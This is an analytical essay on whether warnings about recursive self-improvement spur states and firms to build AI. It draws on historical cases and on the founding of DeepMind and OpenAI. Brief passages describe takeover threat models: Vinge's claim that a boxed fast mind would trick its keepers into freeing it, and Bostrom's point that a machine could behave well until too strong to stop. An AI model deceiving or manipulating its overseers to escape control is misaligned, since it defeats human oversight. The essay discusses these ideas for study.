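# Do public warnings that AI could speed up its own development encourage states and firms to pursue it?

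## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In automated AI research, AI systems design, code, run and interpret the experiments used to develop better AI. If the resulting systems are better at this research than earlier ones, they can build more capable successors, which can then do the same. This process is called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is the very fast rise in AI capability that would follow if each round of improvement made the next one faster or larger. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about this possibility since the middle of the twentieth century, and much of their writing warns about it.

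Some people think the warnings backfire. States, firms and investors who hear that AI could speed up its own development, and that this would be dangerous, also learn that something very powerful may be within reach, and some of them may pursue it. This is a causal claim, so showing that a laboratory was founded after a warning doesn't establish it, because the laboratory might have been founded anyway.

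### What the warnings are about

The usual starting point is a 1965 passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good, which the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

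"Unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find or part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. They also complain, rightly, that people use the terms inconsistently. They define an intelligence explosion mathematically, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term more loosely, for an acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any version of the loop, including those where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, the loop can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents,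 automated tests and computers, so the term does not require a single program rewriting its own code.

Whether the loop fades or grows depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. In the simplest model that Ord discusses, the speed of improvement is proportional to the current level of capability raised to a power, r. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes twelve months. The equation then gives these times, in months, for the doublings that follow:

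| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0.5 (fades) | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 | 135 |
| r = 1 (steady) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| r = 1.5 (grows) | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |

AI helps to build AI in the top row too, but its help doesn't keep up with the rising difficulty of the work. In the bottom row, the doubling time shrinks so fast that, mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something would stop it, such as the time needed for each trip around the loop, which would have to approach zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise places the start of self-amplifying progress at a threshold in the loop's strength rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

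Nobody knows which row describes the real world. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for a closely related measure with the same dividing line at 1, drawn from the history of three subfields of AI. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if those values held after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, but they note that the data are thin and the modelling assumptions stylised. Cunningham and colleagues study the loop as it runs today. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, and find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point now raises it by 9%, and they think this figure has been rising. The two results are compatible because Chan and colleagues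 consider a future in which AI does all the research, whereas today it does some.

Warnings about an intelligence explosion are awkward because the facts that make it frightening are largely the ones that would make a government or company want it. One danger Ord lists is that faster progress would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Readers who expect to lose have a reason to call for restraint, but those who think they could win, or are sure that a rival is already trying, have a reason to start work.

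### Three ways for true information to do harm

The term for this problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A post for the research group Convergence Analysis stresses that the definition requires only a risk of harm, not actual harm. A paper on a dangerous-looking technology can therefore be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe.

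Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by what passes from one person to another. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a developer with the right training needs to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to ideas or data that are already "known". His example is a public debate about defending against viral attacks, from which an enemy may infer that viruses are a better place to look for weapons than explosives or chemicals. The debate shortens the enemy's search through the countless ways to do harm.

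The same warning about AI can be an idea hazard for one reader and an attention hazard for another. An essay explaining how AI might automate its own development gives a new idea to a finance minister who has never heard of the possibility. A machine-learning researcher who read Good as a student already knows the idea, but after reading the same essay she may make it a top priority because she notices that serious people now expect it to happen within a few years.

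The two charges require different evidence. Proof that the researcher already knew the idea refutes the charge that the essay gave it to her, but not the charge that the essay made her act on it. Settling the second charge would require finding a change in her priorities, such as a new budget, a new project, or a plan brought forward. The attention charge is also much too easy to make, because almost any investment in AI comes after some warning, and a critic can always say that the latest one was decisive.

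Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. If the loop turns out to fade, warnings of an imminent explosion were mistaken and would not count as information hazards, even if people who believed them had started a race. Whether warnings encourage pursuit depends on what readers believe.

The existence of a hazard does not by itself mean that people should keep quiet. Bostrom allows that thinking about existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, could do more harm than good. But he also says that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often draw attention to it, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers.

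### The links in the claim, and four questions

A warning backfires only if four things happen. First, an actor able to build the technology or pay for it has to notice the warning. One such reader may be enough, and the number of other readers doesn't matter at this step. Second, that actor has to conclude that the technology is powerful and near. It could instead decide that the technology is fantasy, a century off, or too dangerous to pursue. Third, it has to build or fund something it otherwise would not have, or do so sooner. Fourth, the risk this adds has to outweigh the caution that the warning produced in everyone else. Some writers expect that it usually will, since those able to build may act on a warning more readily than those able to restrain them, but this too has to be shown case by case.

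The claim fails if any link fails. Four questions test the links in a given episode:

1. **Did the warning reach the actor first?** The actor may have got the idea from its own scientists, from a rival or from a novel. A document that the actor wrote at the time is the best evidence. A founder's recollection in an interview ten years later is worth less.
2. **Would the actor have come to the idea anyway?** It helps to know how many other people had the idea independently, and how soon.
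3. **What did the actor do differently?** Money, staff and dates count for more here than talk.
4. **What restraint did the warning also cause?** This includes laws, safety research, delays, and people who decided to work on something else.

Together the answers approximate the warning's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. They can't measure it exactly because nobody can observe the world without the warning. A survey of visible cases will also tend to overstate how often warnings backfire, because a company inspired by a warning is easy to find, while a project that somebody quietly decided against leaves almost no trace.

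### Al-Qaeda and the bag of sugar

In November 1997 the US Secretary of Defense, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, about germ weapons. He wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our ..." by repeatedly saying how simply anyone could make them from easily available materials. The American journalist Alan Cullison later found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul.

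This is unusually good evidence that a warning reached an actor, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, with no audience to impress. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, says only that the warning was possibly Cohen's. It also reports a rival account from George Tenet, the former director of the CIA, who traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

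Al-Qaeda might have pursued germ weapons without the American warnings, because it was already looking for weapons of mass destruction. The organisation that took formal shape in the early 1990s had a committee for such weapons, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. Al-Zawahiri describes an idea hazard, since he says that the group had not been aware of germ weapons. The wider record fits an attention hazard better, because the group already wanted some means of mass killing and American alarm drew its attention to one.

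Al-Zawahiri and Atif then started a small programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, but he could obtain neither a disease-causing strain of anthrax nor the vaccines to protect the staff, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree, continued the work in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of 2001 ended it. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than the intelligence agencies had first estimated, but it produced no known attack. The claim that had caught al-Zawahiri's attention, that such weapons were simple to make, was wrong. An attacker has to find the right strain, grow spores in bulk, refine them and disperse them, and Aum Shinrikyo had failed at this with far more money.

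Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, drew the strongest conclusion from the memo when he wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2006) that exaggeration of the threat was "almost certainly the single major factor" behind terrorist groups' interest in bioweapons. The memo supports this claim for al-Qaeda, but much less for terrorist groups in general. Aum Shinrikyo was already spraying a harmless strain of anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, four years before Cohen's broadcast.

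The alarm also led to precautions. Leitenberg puts American spending at $33 billion, and reports that some scientists and politicians privately admitted the exaggeration but thought that without it the country would spend too little on prevention. He objects that nobody carried out a risk analysis before spending the money. Without one, it is hard to say how much safer the spending made the country, and so whether the warning did more harm than good, even in a case where the actor wrote in its own memo that the warning had prompted its interest.

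### The letter to Roosevelt

The physicist Leo Szilárd at first tried to keep his idea for a nuclear chain reaction secret. He conceived of it in London in 1933, applied for a patent the next year, and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to hide it from Germany, according to *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*. After scientists in Germany split the uranium atom, Szilárd, by then living in the United States, took a different approach. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

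Roosevelt's reply, dated 19 October, told Einstein that he had set up a committee to study uranium. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes this as the first of many decisions that led to the American bomb. The Library of Congress (2020) records that by November the committee had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments. The steps that began with a warning of a terrible weapon thus ended in a programme to build one. The Atomic Heritage Foundation has "no doubt" that the letter was vital.

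The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the bomb depended on Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Roosevelt had heard about fission before the letter arrived. The committee he set up mostly produced reports, and by early 1941 it had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. News from Britain changed American minds. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had worked out for themselves that a bomb was practicable, and the British government's MAUD Committee took up their work. A draft of its report reached Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American military research, in July 1941. The physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain to press the case, Bush took the work away from the old committee, and by late 1942 the Manhattan Project was under way.

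That two-year stall is the best evidence in the dispute, and it favours Wellerstein. The letter prompted its reader to act, but only modestly, and the larger programme had another cause. Warnings may still have had much to do with the bomb, since Frisch and Peierls gave one too. They argued in their memorandum that all the theoretical data were in print, so Germany might well be developing the weapon already. Two groups of refugees reached the same fear within a year of each other, which suggests that somebody would have raised the alarm even if Szilárd had not. Similarly, the physicist Ernest Lawrence judged in a postwar note, quoted by Wellerstein, that Americans would have discovered fission within a few weeks if the Germans had kept it secret.

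The letter led to almost no restraint, but Szilárd wasn't asking for any. He wanted the United States to act before Germany did, and it acted, though the German programme never came close to a bomb. By 1945 he feared the American weapon instead and was drafting a petition for the project's scientists to sign. The letter's purpose therefore differed from that of a warning meant to slow AI down. It was also sent privately to a single head of government, so it is better evidence of what one well-placed reader can do than of the effects of public alarm.

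People who credit a warning for their actions may do so partly to justify themselves. Wellerstein notes that after the war the US government slipped Einstein's letter into many early copies of the Smyth Report, its official account of how it had built the bomb. He reads this as self-justification, because the bomb would be harder to object to if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary. An AI founder who says that a warning prompted his work may be telling the truth, but he too has a reason to invoke the warner's good reputation.

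## 1965 to 2014: early warnings and the founding of DeepMind

Most of the first texts on the intelligence explosion are both warnings and invitations. I. J. Good described the danger in a paper that called for building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected the end of the human era and listed research projects that would bring it closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known person to warn about superhuman AI, began by trying to hasten its arrival. In 2010, two speakers at a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute founded the London company DeepMind with a third partner. Its founding is the first substantial case for the claim that such warnings backfire.

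### Good's argument for building the machine

Good (1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," by which he meant a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Good had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, using some of the first electronic computers. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book, Barrat suspects that this experience shaped the paper. Machines had helped to save Britain, and by the 1960s new problems, including nuclear weapons, seemed to need more intelligence than people had.

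Good's well-known 1965 argument about an intelligence explosion explains what happens once the first machine able to start one exists, but not why anybody would pay for that machine. Good had addressed that question three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978 and thought it would be well worth the price.

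In the 1965 paper, Good used similar reasoning against the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but replied that if somebody could build one, double the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. The weak step in this investment argument is the assumption that double the money would be enough. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good had conceded that a brain above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organisation, as companies and countries can, though he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such ceiling.

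He also expected the machines to cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation. He worried that rival machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to merge. By 1965 he had added a condition that now reads as the warning. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

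Barrat complains that people who quote this passage usually leave out both the opening sentence about survival and the condition about docility. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes the call to build the machine but omits the condition.

Good changed his mind late in life. In 1998 the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, gave him an award and asked him for a biography. Writing in the third person, he quoted his old sentence about survival and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, after Good's death in 2009, and published the passage in 2013, three years after DeepMind was founded. When DeepMind's founders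 started the company, they could therefore have read Good's recommendation to build the machines, but they almost certainly had not read his retraction.

There is little sign that anyone acted on the 1965 paper at the time, either to pursue the technology or to prevent it. In 1970 Good published another paper proposing an association to discuss what superintelligent machines would mean for society, but nothing came of the proposal. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) seem to have been the first to cite the 1970 paper for its discussion of machine superintelligence.

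### Vinge's case against a ban

Vinge (1993), who taught at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The essay used "the Singularity" for the point at which superhuman intelligence would make existing models of the future useless. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He credited Good with describing runaway growth in machine intelligence but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered human extinction possible and suggested that it might not be the worst outcome.

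He then said that governments couldn't stop it, even if all of them understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it. Because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety rules built into a machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. He thought physical confinement would fail too, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years, by its own clock, to think of helpful advice that would incidentally set it free.

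Vinge's argument holds only if the advantage is irresistible at every step and nobody can enforce an agreement. Biological weapons offer some support for this. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and secretly expanded its own programme. But the United States had already renounced its offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, a decision that is hard to reconcile with Vinge's argument.

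If Vinge was right that the technology will arrive however frightened governments are, warnings can't do much harm either, because it would arrive without them. Anyone who thinks that warnings start races has to believe that the race was avoidable, or at least that its starting date wasn't fixed. Vinge allowed for something like this when he called people "the initiators", who could still set the conditions under which the change began, though he admitted that the right way to do so might not be clear.

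He suggested working on what he called intelligence amplification, meaning computers and networks that make people smarter. He proposed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, better decision-support software, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He hoped this route would be easier than pure AI, but he said explicitly that he wasn't proposing less money for AI research. The essay was well suited to recruiting people to build the technology, because a reader who accepted all of it would think that the technology might kill everyone, that abstaining was useless, and that there was interesting work to do.

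Some computer builders were already considering how to make a thinking machine, without Vinge's prompting. He mentions a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992 to investigate "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". Most participants estimated that computers would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years.

### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

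Vinge recruited at least one person, Yudkowsky, who has said that he took up the idea of the Singularity as a teenager after reading Vinge's earlier work. In November 1996, at seventeen, he announced a web page whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) set out the technologies, resources and actions that the project would need and proposed an institution to carry it out. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000.

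These documents are strong evidence because Yudkowsky wrote them at the time, before he had a reputation to protect. They show that as a young man he read about a change that might end the human era and decided to speed it up. His decision had a negligible effect on AI, since neither he nor the institute ever produced an advanced system.

His view reversed over the next few years. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done. By then he was arguing for what he called Friendly AI, which meant designing a machine's goals to make it safe for people. He also recalls arguing with people who hoped to build general AI, and says he "sort-of-succeeded" in convincing one man that he had to take the problem into account. The warning made this would-be builder somewhat more cautious,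 though he probably had no chance of succeeding anyway.

The institute changed with its founder. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues said its aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Still, its staff did not usually ask anyone to give up the goal of creating such an explosion. Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, and Salamon argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously, and they wanted to make a controlled one more likely. An ambitious reader could easily take this as a reason to pursue an intelligence explosion, with advice to be careful.

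Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, became the institute's most important patron. He got to know Yudkowsky around 2005 and gave the institute more than $1 million over the following years. He also backed the Singularity Summit, a conference that the institute ran from 2006 to 2012, starting at Stanford University. Nick Bostrom, who feared that the Singularity could be fatal, appeared at the same events as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected it to be mostly wonderful. AI researchers also came to describe their own work. While the institute warned about the technology, it was also bringing people who wanted to build it together with people who could fund it.

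### Legg, Hassabis and Thiel

Shane Legg knew this circle well, but he had first learned about general AI from people who wanted to build it. Around 2000 he worked at a New York start-up run by Ben Goertzel, who hoped to create a machine with broad, human-like intelligence. Legg later suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for that goal. Legg has said in interviews that Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read at about the same time, convinced him that human-level AI was feasible in his lifetime. Neither Goertzel nor Kurzweil warned much about AI. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) granted that AGI had risks but wrote that he had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the institute's much stronger claims about them.

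Legg took the danger more seriously than Goertzel did. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, was mainly a mathematical attempt to define and measure intelligence in any kind of agent, but it closed by discussing how much power a superintelligent machine might have and how badly things could go. A Canadian offshoot of the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize. In 2011, when DeepMind was already running, he told an interviewer on LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky had started, that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. It is hard to argue that DeepMind's founders simply hadn't absorbed the warning, since Legg accepted it while building the technology.

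Demis Hassabis came to AI by a different route. He was a chess prodigy who co-designed the hit video game *Theme Park* at seventeen, studied computer science at Cambridge and then ran his own games studio. After closing it in 2005, he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. He has often said he did this to get ideas from the brain for building AI, which he says he chose as his life's work in his teens. A founder's recollection deserves some suspicion, but his career fits it, since successful game designers rarely retrain in the neuroscience of memory without some further plan.

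Legg and Hassabis met in 2009 at University College London's Gatsby unit, which works on theoretical neuroscience and machine learning. The Singularity Institute had no part in their meeting. The two recruited Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family, as a third founder, and looked for an investor who would pay for years of research without a product. Most investors then regarded AGI as science fiction. Thiel was a promising exception, and both men spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010.

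Accounts of the next step differ in emphasis. Hassabis has said that he prepared for months for a brief conversation with Thiel. At a party at Thiel's house, he talked about chess instead of pitching the company. Thiel also played, and they discussed why the balance between bishops and knights makes the game so rich. Thiel invited them back to discuss the business. Cade Metz, reporting for the *New York Times* in 2021, wrote that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel at the house. Both accounts can be true, but Metz's gives the best-known warner a personal role in making the connection, while in Hassabis's the summit mainly provided access to Thiel. Sam Altman of OpenAI later also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded.

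By most accounts, Thiel's first investment in DeepMind was about £1.4 million, a little over $2 million at the time. Some attribute it to Thiel himself and others to his firm, Founders Fund. He had been funding the institute's work for several years by then, so he had certainly heard the warnings, but it is much less clear what he thought of them. He was also funding research on ageing and a plan for floating cities, and a taste for radical technology would explain the investment just as well as the warnings would.

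Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, is a clearer example. He read Yudkowsky's writing in 2009 and became convinced that advanced AI could kill everyone. He then became an early investor in DeepMind, partly, he has said, to stay close to the work and have a say in its safety. The warning led directly to money for a developer, but Tallinn also gave money to the Singularity Institute and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

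### Would DeepMind have existed without the warnings?

Legg, Thiel and Tallinn had encountered the warnings before DeepMind was founded. The evidence for Legg is especially good because he wrote about the danger in 2008. No comparable document shows that a warning led Hassabis to pursue AI, and he seems to have planned to build it long before he met Legg.

The idea of AGI would have survived without any warning. AI researchers had wanted to build machines with human-level abilities since the field began in the 1950s, and Goertzel was trying to do it while rejecting the institute's fears. Even Legg's first enthusiasm came from Kurzweil's optimism. The claim that warnings gave DeepMind's founders the idea is therefore weak. The claim that warnings made AGI seem important and near, at least to Legg, is stronger, but he was working on AGI before he was writing about its dangers.

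The warnings may have helped DeepMind raise money. In 2010 a start-up with no product that promised to build AGI had few potential investors. The Singularity Institute had spent years cultivating one of them, Thiel, and it gave the founders a place to speak and access to his home. Without its warnings, the institute would have been a different organisation, and Thiel might never have funded it. But a conference run purely by enthusiasts could have served the founders equally well. Thiel could invest without believing that AI might cause extinction, and Hassabis won him over by talking about chess.

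If Thiel had refused, Hassabis and Legg would probably have had to wait, find a more conventional investor or stay in universities. Any wait would have been fairly short, because in autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a large neural network that made far fewer errors than its rivals. Companies then began to compete for anyone who could build such systems. Google had already started a deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and in early 2013 it bought Hinton's small company after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid. Facebook opened an AI laboratory at the end of that year. None of this depended on Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky, since the network's accuracy and its obvious commercial uses were enough to attract companies.

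The warning circle probably brought DeepMind forward by roughly two or three years. This estimate is a judgement from the dates and could be too high or too low. Without the circle, Hassabis might have gone back to academic neuroscience and never founded the company, or he might have found another backer within months, in which case the circle made hardly any difference.

A two-year head start mattered more than usual in this period. It let DeepMind hire specialists in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, before the large companies wanted them. In December 2013 its researchers published a single learning method that could play several Atari games from the pixels on the screen. A month later Google agreed to buy the company for a reported $400 million to $650 million. If the founders had started in 2012 or 2013, they would have faced far richer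 competitors for staff and might have joined one of them. The early start also had effects after the sale. Elon Musk, another early investor, later helped to found OpenAI partly because he distrusted DeepMind under Google.

None of this proves that the warnings made advanced AI as a whole arrive sooner. Many of the people DeepMind hired would otherwise have done similar research elsewhere. The company brought them together, gave them time and set an explicit aim. General progress in neural networks came mainly from faster chips, larger datasets and decades of university research.

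### What the founders' caution achieved

The warnings also led one of DeepMind's founders, Legg, to worry about what he was making. He took charge of the company's safety work, and it later built one of the first dedicated safety teams at a major AI developer. In 2016 DeepMind's Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a method for designing learning systems that don't learn to resist being interrupted. In 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI researchers, including Legg, showed how to train a system on human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They intended this as a safety technique, but it also became part of the training that made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so it counts both as safety work and as a contribution to commercial AI.

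The sale to Google is the clearest test of how much restraint the founders could impose, because Google badly wanted the company. The two main conditions they obtained were an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology and a ban on using DeepMind's work for military purposes. These terms were remarkable for 2014, when hardly any other technology company was negotiating over the dangers of an AI system that nobody yet knew how to build.

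The conditions turned out to be weak, and the founders had far less bargaining power after the sale than before it. Google never published the board's membership, and outsiders saw no sign that the board had constrained anything. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter objecting to Google's contracts with military organisations, and in February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

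Their caution may still have been useful, depending on who would have led the field in their place. Without DeepMind, the strongest industrial laboratories of 2014 would probably have been Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory, whose first director, Yann LeCun, has long dismissed fears of AI taking over. Neither began with a founder who ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. If a worried leader makes a laboratory much safer, a two-year head start for DeepMind might have been worth accepting. The record of the sale is a reason to think that a leader's worry adds little safety, at least where a much larger owner can overrule it.

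## 2014 to 2016: Superintelligence and the founding of OpenAI

In July 2014, six months after Google agreed to buy DeepMind, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines far more capable than people might arrive and what they might do. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter within weeks. In December 2015 he and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched OpenAI with several AI researchers and engineers. The founders feared advanced AI but set out to build it. They later fell out, went to court and published their old emails, so their motives are easier to study than those of DeepMind's founders.

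### Why it mattered who came first

Bostrom described the speed of an intelligence explosion as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. He called the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it a takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

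He then asked how far behind the nearest rival would be. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the gaps for other strategic technologies mostly ran from a few months to a few years. A rival two years behind can still catch up if a takeoff lasts thirty years, but if it lasts a week, the leading project will finish before a rival three months behind has begun its own. The leader might then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom defined as a lead large enough for complete world domination.

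The people who built the machine might not benefit from this advantage. Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and that a machine with dangerous goals could behave well until it was too strong to stop. If the first team to build one hadn't solved this control problem, it would suffer along with everyone else.

Readers could draw opposite conclusions from this. If they doubted that anyone would solve the control problem in time, they had a reason to oppose building the machine at all. But if they thought that a careful team could solve it and that a careless team was ahead, they had a reason to start a careful team and hurry. Bostrom himself warned that teams in a close race would skimp on safety, and he wanted developers to collaborate and share the benefits with all of humanity.

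But Bostrom also gave readers a reason to think that abstaining was useless. Near the end of the book, he compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. A single child could put it down and fetch an adult, but with many children, each holding a separate trigger, he thought the chance that all of them would put it down was almost negligible. Vernor Vinge had made much the same point in 1993. Anyone who accepts this argument is likely to focus on who should build the machine rather than whether to build it.

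### How the worry reached Musk and Altman

Musk was worried about AI before *Superintelligence* came out. His biographer Walter Isaacson reports that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warned him about the danger in 2012, and that Musk then invested in DeepMind partly to keep watch on it. So the first person known to have warned Musk was building the technology himself. In his later lawsuit, Musk said he had tried to stop DeepMind's sale to Google after learning of it at the end of 2013. OpenAI (2025) responded in a court filing that it didn't know enough to confirm or deny this.

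Musk began warning the public about AI in 2014. In August he recommended Bostrom's book and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, compared building it to summoning a demon, and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulation.

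In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks, brought several dozen people to a private conference in Puerto Rico. They included Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Vinge, DeepMind's three founders and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher and one of the two students who had won the 2012 image-recognition contest with Geoffrey Hinton. An open letter that accompanied the meeting called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, but not for a halt to AI development. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the two older institutes working on the problem, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, at about $1 million each, so his gift equalled roughly five years of their combined spending.

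Altman described his fears about AI in two blog posts in February and March 2015. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In the second, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he guessed that the technology was still decades away and called on governments to regulate it, for example by requiring a person's approval before each new round of improvement by software that can improve itself. He also wrote that good regulation would slow down the "bad guys" and speed up the "good guys", because what happened with the first superhuman AI would matter so much. Altman was already using Bostrom's point about a decisive lead as a reason to help some developers go faster.

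That March, Altman and Musk also began preparing an open letter asking the US government to regulate AI, and ten weeks later Altman made a different proposal.

### Five steps from a warning to a laboratory

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. Musk's lawyers quoted the exchange in his complaint, and OpenAI referred the court to the email for its exact contents. In June Altman sent a fuller plan for a laboratory that would build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed.

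Taken together with the blog posts, the emails contain this argument:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AI.
2. Whoever builds the first general AI may decide what happens to everyone else.
3. Google, which now owns DeepMind, is likely to be first.
4. Google shouldn't be first.
5. A new non-profit laboratory could hire enough of the best researchers to get there first, and would be safer.

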